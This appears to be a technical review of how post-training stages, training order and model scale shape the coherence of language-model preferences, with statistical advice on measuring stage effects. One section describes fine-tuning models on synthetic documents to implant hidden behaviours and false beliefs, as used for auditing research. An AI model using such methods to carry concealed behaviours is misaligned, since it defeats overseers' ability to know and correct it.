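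Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. SFT cut their excess distortion from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12. New wordings raised it by at most 0.02, while new subjects doubled or tripled it. The two parts of a coherent decision therefore generalise differently, and a single accuracy score would not have shown this difference.

Training on written calculations gave the lowest errors on familiar wordings, under 2 per cent for the three strongest models. But on unfamiliar classes, three of the six models did worse than their original versions did when asked to reason step by step. The training calculations followed a fixed pattern for each wording, and the models may have learned these patterns better than the principle behind them.

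A low error rate doesn't prove that a model weighs its belief against the payoffs. In four of the five cost pairs that Yamin and colleagues used, one mistake costs at least five times as much as the other. A model that always avoids the costlier mistake will be right in all four whenever the probability it assigns is between 17 and 83 per cent. If it guesses when the costs are equal, its error rate will be only 10 per cent, even though it never uses its belief. Scoring separately the problems where this shortcut gives the wrong answer would show whether a model uses its belief.

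In half of the problems, the researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The correct response was to name what was missing and make no choice. When answering directly, the untouched models identified the situation correctly only 11 to 43 per cent of the time, and SFT raised this to between 85 and 99.7 per cent. But the models trained on this task still misapplied the utilities in 12 to 27 per cent of the complete problems. For five of the six models, overall accuracy was best when one model checked for missing costs and passed the complete problems to another, which had been trained only on complete problems with written calculations. These second models erred in 2 to 18 per cent of the complete problems they received.

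All of this concerns utilities that the prompt supplies, not preferences of the model's own.

### Installing a utility function

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes an attempt to put the utilities into the weights. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to choose between financial assets according to

U = m − β( m² + s² ),

where m is an asset's expected return in per cent, s is its standard deviation, and β sets the aversion to risk. One copy had a target β of 0.0001, which is nearly neutral towards risk, and the other a target of 0.0045. Take a choice between an asset with a return of 8 and a standard deviation of 15, and one with a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 40. The first copy should prefer the second asset (11.8 against 8.0), and the other copy should prefer the first (6.7 against 4.2).

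The loss pushed the log-odds of A over B towards κ(U(A) − U(B)), where κ sets how firm the preference should be. The training therefore specified the strength of each preference as well as its direction, whereas ordinary SFT would train the model to answer "A" or "B".

On menus that the models hadn't seen, the fitted values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper reports that both targets fall within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but they are about 4.3 and 3.5 of its own standard errors from the fitted values. The differences are small in practice, at 13 per cent of a very small target and just over 1 per cent of the other, so the installation clearly worked for choices of this kind.

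Adding a clearly worse third asset had often shifted the original models' preference between the other two. The loss therefore included terms that directly trained invariance. Two identical assets should get equal probability, swapping two assets should reverse the log-odds, and adding a worse third asset should not change the log-odds between the first two. An earlier version of the training lacked these terms and concentrated on the utility function.

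The study scores invariance as 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in log-odds that the third asset causes. The table's last column converts each average score back to a value of D and divides it by the fitted κ. This gives the rough size of the third asset's effect in percentage points of expected return.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Invariance score | Fitted κ | Disturbance in points of return |
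|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.920 | 0.04 | 4.2 |
| Utility only, β = 0.0045 | 0.587 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| Utility only, β = 0.0001 | 0.355 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| With invariance terms, β = 0.0045 | 0.800 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| With invariance terms, β = 0.0001 | 0.948 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

Teaching the model only the utility function made its invariance much worse by the study's score, but the original model's preferences were so weak that its log-odds could not move very far. Relative to the strength of each model's preferences, the third asset shifted the original model's log-odds the most. Sharpening a model's preferences usually makes it look more coherent, but this score makes a sharpened model look less coherent.

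The invariance terms improved results on both measures. The comparison is cleaner at β = 0.0045, where the training menus were built in the same way, than at β = 0.0001, where the later version also had more data, longer training and a different target for κ. The study concludes that invariance failures aren't fixed properties of the original model, which seems right for portfolio choices. But at β = 0.0045, the share of testable triples without a cycle fell from 99.9 to 95.8 per cent.

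The model improved on a property its training targeted, as happened with negated questions in the summary experiment. The study doesn't test the fine-tuned models outside finance, so it can't show whether adding a library to the options would still change their choice between a clinic and a park.

### Losing coherence to narrow training

Researchers who want a model with a particular belief or hidden behaviour often write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company reports, that describe it as real. They then train the model to predict this text, using the same loss as pretraining and SFT.

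Nutter and colleagues trained OLMo 3 32B on documents about an AI model that has a hidden concern for animal welfare. They trained one update (a set of changes to the weights) from each of the SFT, DPO and final Instruct checkpoints. When they applied each update to the final checkpoint, its μ-decisiveness fell from 61.3 to between 31.9 and 44.2.

Ordinary benchmarks would have shown little sign of the change in coherence. After training on the documents, the final checkpoint's score fell from 47.5 to 47.0 on GPQA-Diamond and from 96.0 to 94.6 on school-level mathematics. Its scores for broad knowledge and for following instructions fell by between four and five points. Earlier work that Nutter and colleagues cite had found that fine-tuning commonly lowers μ-decisiveness.

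Researchers build these models to have an odd trait, so they aren't necessarily broken if they no longer behave like ordinary assistants. Some other symptoms also have simpler explanations. For example, Qwen models from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, often fail to use their thinking blocks properly, but their developers trained them in a chat format without thinking tags. The drop in μ-decisiveness is harder to dismiss because it covers 500 outcomes, most of them unrelated to the trait.

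Nutter and colleagues don't report held-out accuracy, which would help to show whether preferences became weaker or more contradictory. Their results for Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, suggest that its answers stayed firm but became less consistent with one another. An update that lowered the model's μ-decisiveness from 62 to 54 only slightly reduced a raw score that seems to measure the firmness of individual answers, from 98.2 to 94.8. Agreement between the two orders of presentation fell from 69.8 to 65.2 per cent.

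### Training first and adding the change later

Nutter and colleagues suspected that the documents were interfering with what the model had learned in post-training. To avoid this, they trained the version of the model from before post-training on the documents, then added the resulting change to the post-trained model. They call this method grafting.

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and training adds something to each of them. Let θ_base be the weights of the base model, θ_post the weights after post-training, and Δ the change that results from training the base model on the documents. The grafted model is

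θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base).

The right-hand side starts with the base model, then adds the effects of the documents and of post-training. This equals real training in that order only if post-training would change the weights by the same amount after training on the documents as it did from the base model. But each change depends on the weights it starts from. Suppose post-training raises one weight from 2.0 to 2.5, and the documents would raise the base model's weight by 0.1. Grafting gives 2.6. Training the finished model directly on the documents might instead lower the weight from 2.5 to 2.2, undoing part of post-training.

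On the final OLMo 3 Instruct checkpoint, the grafted model scored 63.4, slightly above the unmodified model. Adding the same update to the SFT and DPO checkpoints left μ-decisiveness level or raised it by up to 2.9 points. Updates trained after SFT lowered scores, even on checkpoints other than the ones they were trained on. In this lineage, moving an update to another checkpoint therefore preserved scores only when the update had been trained on a checkpoint from before post-training.

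The table shows the change in μ-decisiveness in each of the main experiments.

| Model and documents | Trained after post-training | Grafted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct, one behaviour | −17 to −29 | +2 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think, one behaviour | −12 to −15 | +2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, four behaviours | −43 | −12 |
| Qwen3-14B, four behaviours | −32 | −21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one behaviour | −11 | −4 |
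| Qwen3-14B, five false facts | −35 | −5 |

Grafting did less damage in every row, but it wasn't always harmless. The Llama result looks milder than the first Qwen3-14B result partly because μ-decisiveness changes slowly near the top of its scale. If the utilities are normally distributed, grafting cut their spread by roughly half in both models.

Alternatively, the grafted update may have disturbed the model less because it taught the model less. In OLMo 3 Instruct, it raised the average probability the model gave to the documents' invented companies and products being real from 24 to only 48 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for direct training. A judge found that the model's written answers expressed belief in them 90 per cent of the time after direct training and never after grafting.

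Nutter and colleagues tested this explanation with the false facts, such as Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. They stopped direct training early, when the model's level of belief in these facts matched the grafted model's.

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false facts | μ-decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training, full run | 92.8% | 30.6 |
| Direct training, stopped early | 84.2% | 33.1 |
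| Grafted | 81.8% | 60.1 |

When belief was nearly equal, the gap in μ-decisiveness was still 27 points, so weak learning can't explain most of the benefit in this experiment. Weak learning could still explain much of the benefit in OLMo 3, which has no matched comparison.

Grafting is also less reliable when the training data consists of conversations. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B directly on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to 15 per cent of unrelated questions. The grafted model did so for 0.13 per cent, and reached a rate similar to the directly trained model's only when they tripled the update. The results for documents therefore don't show that SFT on conversations would be harmless if it came earlier.

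The best test of training order is to run the stages in both orders, which Nutter and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B-Base and a short post-training run of their own. μ-decisiveness was 16.3 when the documents came before post-training and 10.8 when they came after, compared with 17.6 for a control without them. The difference is in the expected direction, but a model with no preferences could score about 16 on this measure, so these results are weak evidence about coherence. The Nemotron models had longer post-training. One trained on documents about good conduct before SFT scored 57, compared with 62 for its control and 54 for the grafted version. Putting documents first may therefore still reduce coherence somewhat, but nobody trained this model on them afterwards for comparison.

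SFT raised coherence in the experiments on decisions, while a closely related kind of training on documents lowered it here, so the effect of an SFT stage depends on what its examples teach. It also depends on when the training happens. A narrow round of fine-tuning at the end may lower measured coherence even though the same material would have done little harm before post-training. To check for this, researchers can train the base model on the last round's data, add the resulting weight change to the checkpoint from before that round, and run the preference test on both this model and the one fine-tuned at the end. They should first confirm that the two models have learned the material equally well.

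## Separating the effect of a stage from the effect of scale

The experiments so far changed the training and mostly kept the model's size fixed. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model changes both. Separating the two effects requires at least four models from one family: a small one and a large one, each before and after the stage.

### A grid of sizes and stages

Suppose the four models get these scores out of 100 on some test of coherence.

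| | Base | Tuned | Effect of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 78 | +18 |
| Large | 70 | 85 | +15 |
| Effect of scale | +10 | +7 | |

The small base model and the large tuned model are 25 points apart. If we tune the small model first and then make it larger, the stage accounts for 18 points and scale for 7. If we make the base model larger first and then tune it, the stage accounts for 15 points and scale for 10. Both splits are correct. Averaging them gives 16.5 points for the stage and 8.5 for scale, but reporting the scores of all four models is more informative.

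The stage adds 3 points less to the large model than to the small one, a difference called an interaction. It could mean that the stage does less for large models, but it could also come from the scoring, because a model that starts at 70 points has less room to improve than one that starts at 60. If the scores are percentages of tests passed, we can convert them to log-odds, which have no upper limit. The stage then adds 0.86 to the small model and 0.89 to the large one, so the interaction nearly disappears. Ceilings can produce far bigger interactions, since no stage could have added more than 5 points if the large base model had scored 95.

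If a training stage raises the coherence score at one model size and lowers it at another, no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can remove this interaction. The stage's effect therefore depends on model size, or on something that changes with size.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built a real grid, though it measures accuracy on school-level mathematics and not coherence. Li trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with several methods, including SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. (Li calls the starting models "base", but they had already been through post-training.)

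| Size | Starting accuracy | Change from SFT | Change from DPO | Change from SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | +14.4 | +14.4 | +6.5 |
| 1.5B | 31.2% | +23.2 | +17.9 | +7.5 |
| 3B | 10.7% | +7.7 | +3.8 | −3.8 |
| 7B | 75.8% | +0.6 | +8.0 | +10.0 |

SimPO is the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B, so a study of one size could easily have recommended the wrong method for another. Answer format explains much of this pattern. The 3B starting model scores 10.7 per cent when answers must follow the required format and 62.9 per cent under lenient scoring, so most of the 65-point gap between it and the 7B model has little to do with mathematical ability. At 7B, lenient scoring raises the SFT model's accuracy by 3.9 points and lowers the SimPO model's by 4.9, which shrinks SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. Li says that format contributes to the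 reversal, but on these figures it accounts for nearly all of that lead.

### Other differences between the models

A grid only separates stage from scale if little else differs between its cells. Researchers should check at least the following.

- The larger model may have had more post-training, in which case the apparent effect of scale includes the extra training. Compare the number of examples, the number of training steps and the learning rate at each size. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA and the smaller ones in full. To see whether this mattered, Li trained the 3B model both ways and found differences of only 0.3 points for SFT and 1.6 for DPO.
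- Developers often distil small models from large ones, which means training them on the large model's answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of models that gave opposing answers to opinion surveys and used each to answer questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Small models trained on these answers ended up 1 to 6 points apart in their own opinions on average, though the training questions didn't ask for any. If possible, include a small model that has not learned from the large one's answers.
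- Size and capability can come apart. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compare one from Alibaba with one from OpenAI that has far fewer parameters. The Alibaba model is 1.7 times as large in total but uses only about 10 per cent more parameters per token. Mazeika and colleagues relate the fall in preference cycles to scores on the knowledge test MMLU, which measure capability. Post-training can change such scores too, so adjusting for a tuned model's score may remove part of the stage effect. It's safer to use the base model's score, and to check whether the conclusion also holds for total parameters and for parameters used per token.
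- Tuned models follow the answer format better. The three base models in Liu and colleagues' study picked the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the survey questions, so the researchers didn't treat those answers as preferences. Report position bias and invalid answers for every cell of the grid, and score the answers both strictly and leniently.
- Stages differ in how much they sharpen probabilities, and the amount may also depend on size. Run the control with factual questions separately at each size.

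Tülu 3 offers the most complete public grid among the lineages discussed here, with twelve models: three sizes at four points in training.

### Does coherence rise with size in GPT-5.4?

Mazeika and colleagues claim that coherence emerges with scale. Ajayi and colleagues tested this on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using their ladders of gradually improving outcomes. In the table, "rising trend" is the share of curves with a statistically significant rise. "Direct choice" is how often the model picks the better of two steps on the same ladder.

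| Model | Reasoning | Strict monotonicity | Rising trend | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| Standard | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| Nano | On | 58.2% | 76.8% | 98.5% |
| Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Standard | On | 58.6% | 66.3% | 99.4% |

Strict monotonicity is highest for Mini in both modes, and with reasoning on, Nano does about as well as the standard model. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't depend mainly on the number of parameters. But in the table's other two columns, direct choices improve steadily from Nano to the standard model, while rising trends become steadily less common. Since flat curves also get full scores for strict monotonicity, the table is weak evidence for that conclusion. It does count against the narrower idea that a larger model in a family will always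 do better on every test of coherence.

OpenAI has not disclosed how large these models are or how it trained them, so we can't work out how much coherence changes with each doubling in size. We also can't tell whether scale would raise strict monotonicity if training were the same, because Mini may have had more of whatever post-training helps on this test. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make small models more coherent than the models they learn from. That is possible, but testing it would require knowing which models OpenAI distilled, and from what.

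Reasoning also helps the three models by different amounts, adding 32.9 points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the standard model. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the differences, because the odds of passing also rise unequally, by factors of about 4.1, 2.5 and 2.0. Ajayi and colleagues say that reasoning helps most where coherence is weakest. That fits Nano, but the standard model starts below Mini and still gains less. The differences reflect an interaction between model size and a thinking mode, so they don't show how the effect of a training stage depends on size.

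### What a stage inherits

Even a full grid can't separate the effect of a stage from the effect of earlier stages if every model in it went through the stages in the same order. The change at the DPO stage is the effect of DPO on one particular SFT checkpoint, and a different checkpoint might have responded differently. Zephyr is an extreme case, since DPO worked only after SFT. To separate these effects, researchers have to apply the same stage to different checkpoints.

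Liu and colleagues took opinion survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers. They used these to build eleven training sets in which the share of answers from one group ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths made up of SFT, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model samples several answers to a prompt, here eight, and learns to favour those with above-average reward.

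In the main experiment, only the last stage used the chosen mixture, and any earlier stages used balanced data. Liu and colleagues measured amplification, which is how much further a model's answers lean to one side than its training data does. If 70 per cent of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer to 85 per cent of questions, amplification is 15 points. A model that always gave the answer of the majority party in its data would average 25 points.

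The table shows the average over the three models and three ways of grouping people (by party, education and religion), on questions about topics the training covered. The last column gives the models' confidence after training on balanced data, from 0 (an even spread over the options) to 1 (certainty).

| Path | Amplification | Confidence, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | below 0.25 |
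| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | over 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | nearly 0.8 |

Models trained on balanced data mostly had no strong leaning, regardless of training path, but their confidence ranged from below 0.25 to over 0.9. A score that counts only the most likely answer would not show this difference.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. But only the last stage used unbalanced data, so swapping the two methods also changed which one was used on that data. The gap between 4.4 and 12.9 points therefore mixes the effect of order with the difference between DPO and GRPO.

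Comparing training paths with the same last stage is cleaner. GRPO on the same data produced an average of 8.9 points of amplification when it followed SFT directly and 4.4 when a balanced DPO stage came in between, so its effect depended on what came before it. The direction of that dependence varied with the base model. The extra DPO stage cut amplification from about 12 points to 4 in Llama and OLMo, but raised it from about 2 to 6 in Qwen3.

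The drop may occur because DPO makes the model's answers more uniform, while GRPO needs differences in reward among the eight sampled answers. If the model picks one of two options 70 per cent of the time, all eight answers agree in about 6 per cent of cases. If it picks that option 99 per cent of the time, they agree in about 92 per cent of cases, and the model learns almost nothing from those. A stage that makes answers more uniform can therefore weaken the effect of the next stage. This explanation doesn't account for the rise in Qwen3.

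In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models a leaning and then tried to remove it. They started with eleven Llama checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats after SFT ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. A second round of SFT on nearly balanced data could bring all of them back to an even split. DPO on balanced data left them near their starting points, so the same data produced different opinions in different checkpoints. The most extreme checkpoints needed DPO data with a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. Part of the difference between SFT and DPO may come from the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for SFT.

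Leanings were harder still to remove on paths that used both DPO and GRPO. When GRPO came last, four of the eleven Llama checkpoints, five of the Qwen3 checkpoints and eight of the OLMo checkpoints never reached an even split with any mixture. However, these models had trained on the original mixture for two stages before the last one, compared with one stage for models on two-stage paths. The extra training could explain the difference without any interaction between DPO and GRPO.

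Checkpoints with the same final leaning also differed in how easily that leaning could be changed. Liu and colleagues tried to push each model towards the other side and measured the flip rate, the share of answers on its favoured side that switched. The table shows results for three of their five methods on Llama models that had been through three stages.

| Leaning after SFT | Final leaning | Prompt to pick the other side | Shrinking the last stage's update | Fine-tuning on opposing answers |
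|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 11% | 6% | 28% |
| Republican | Democratic | 6% | 57% | 83% |
| Democratic | Republican | 6% | 21% | 62% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 54% | 8% | 41% |
| Neutral | Republican | 15% | 9% | 44% |

Changes to the weights flipped a leaning more easily when later stages had reversed it. For the method that shrinks the last update, this is partly built in, because removing some of the training that reversed a leaning should bring the old one back. The fine-tuning result suggests that a model relearns a leaning it used to have faster than it learns a new one. On two-stage paths the gap was smaller, with flip rates of 35 to 37 per cent after a reversal and 20 to 26 per cent without one. Prompts, by contrast, mostly worked on models that had been neutral after SFT. Each row averages only a few checkpoints, so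 the percentages are only rough.

Liu and colleagues measured the direction and stability of opinions. They didn't look for cycles or fit utilities, so their results can't show which path makes preferences more transitive. Their design would work just as well for that question if a coherence test replaced the survey.

### Estimating a stage effect

A difference between two checkpoints might not recur if someone ran the stage again. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish a single model from the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, each with a different random seed.

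Variation between training runs can be larger than the error from using a limited set of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. The scores spanned 7.7 points, while the usual margin of error for their 1,000 questions was 3.4 points either way. This range was also larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret.

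They also give a formula for the number of runs needed per condition, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5 per cent level:

n ≥ 2 · ( 3.24 · σ / Δ )²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points in their case. If coherence scores varied by the same amount, the 15-point stage effect in the invented grid would need about 2 runs per cell, and the 7-point effect of scale about 9. The 3-point interaction would need about 90, because it combines four noisy scores and the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. These are rough figures, since three runs say little about σ. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, a 95 per cent interval for it runs from about 2 to 28 points. Some training is also much more stable. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a variation of only 0.3 points over three runs. Researchers need to measure the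 variation for their own test and recipe.

Pairing reduces the number of runs needed. The researcher applies the stage to several starting checkpoints, each from its own seed, and calculates the change in each checkpoint from before the stage to after it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this for DPO over five seeds, and the gains vary by much less than their average. The seeds should differ starting at the earliest stage that the claim covers. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats only its last stage from one shared checkpoint, and warns that the spread leaves out variation from earlier stages. It also helps to check that the runs differ, because Li found that a software fault had made supposedly random runs identical, which would have looked like perfect stability.

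With several runs, Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap can combine training noise with noise from the choice of questions. For a stage effect it works like this:

1. Draw a new set of seeds at random from the available ones, allowing repeats. Keep each seed's checkpoints from before and after the stage together.
2. Draw a new set of test items in the same way, and use it for every checkpoint.
3. Recalculate the stage effect.
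4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results is the confidence interval.

Resampling the seeds as well can change the conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which doesn't study language models, one effect had an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075 when the researchers averaged over seeds first. When they also resampled the seeds, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero. Resampling still needs a reasonable number of seeds. With three, it understates the variance between runs by a third on average. With one, it draws the same run every time, so its estimate of training noise is zero.

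The resampled items must be independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, because answers to paraphrases of one question tend to agree. Repeated samples and the two orders of a pair should be kept together for the same reason. In a utility fit, pairs that share an outcome are also related, so it's better to resample outcomes than pairs.

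GPT-5.4 Mini's 54.1 per cent comes from 3,000 curves, 30 from each of 100 ladders. The standard error would be 0.9 points if all the curves were independent, and 5.0 points if the curves from each ladder always passed or failed together. The true standard error is probably between these, though the ladders also share their comparison statements, which could push it higher.

To analyse a whole grid at once, researchers can fit a single statistical model. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar across languages, fits one to 72 training runs. Adapted to sizes and stages, it becomes

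log-odds of passing = μ(size, stage) + a(item) + b(run).

Here μ has a separate value for each cell of the grid, a is how easy an item is, and b is how far a run is above or below the average for its cell. The stage effect at one size is the difference between two values of μ, and the interaction is the difference between two stage effects. Checkpoints from the same lineage aren't independent, so the model should also include a term they share.

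*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends modeling related questions with one term for each group and another for each question within it. For ladders, that means a term for each ladder and one for each combination of ladder and comparison statement. If the analysis pools several coherence tests, it should also let the stage effect vary between tests, since a stage may reduce cycles without reducing framing effects.

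This kind of model can fail when choices are very firm, because the best-fitting log-odds may be infinite if every run passes an item or every run fails it. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) modelled the percentages directly because 82 per cent of its combinations of task and condition were all-or-nothing. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* uses mild prior assumptions about plausible values to keep the estimates finite. Either way, researchers should report the results in percentage points as well as log-odds, because an interaction can appear on one scale and not on the other.

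Most released lineages have just one run per stage, so the data can't separate b from μ. Resampling the items still produces an interval, perhaps a narrow one, but that interval doesn't account for variation across training runs, training data, prompts or model families.

The Tülu 3 grid can help a little because it gives the effect of DPO at three sizes, from separate training runs. If all three effects have the same sign, a single lucky run is a less likely explanation, although the signs would match a quarter of the time even if DPO did nothing. If the effects differ, the grid can't show whether size or training noise is responsible.
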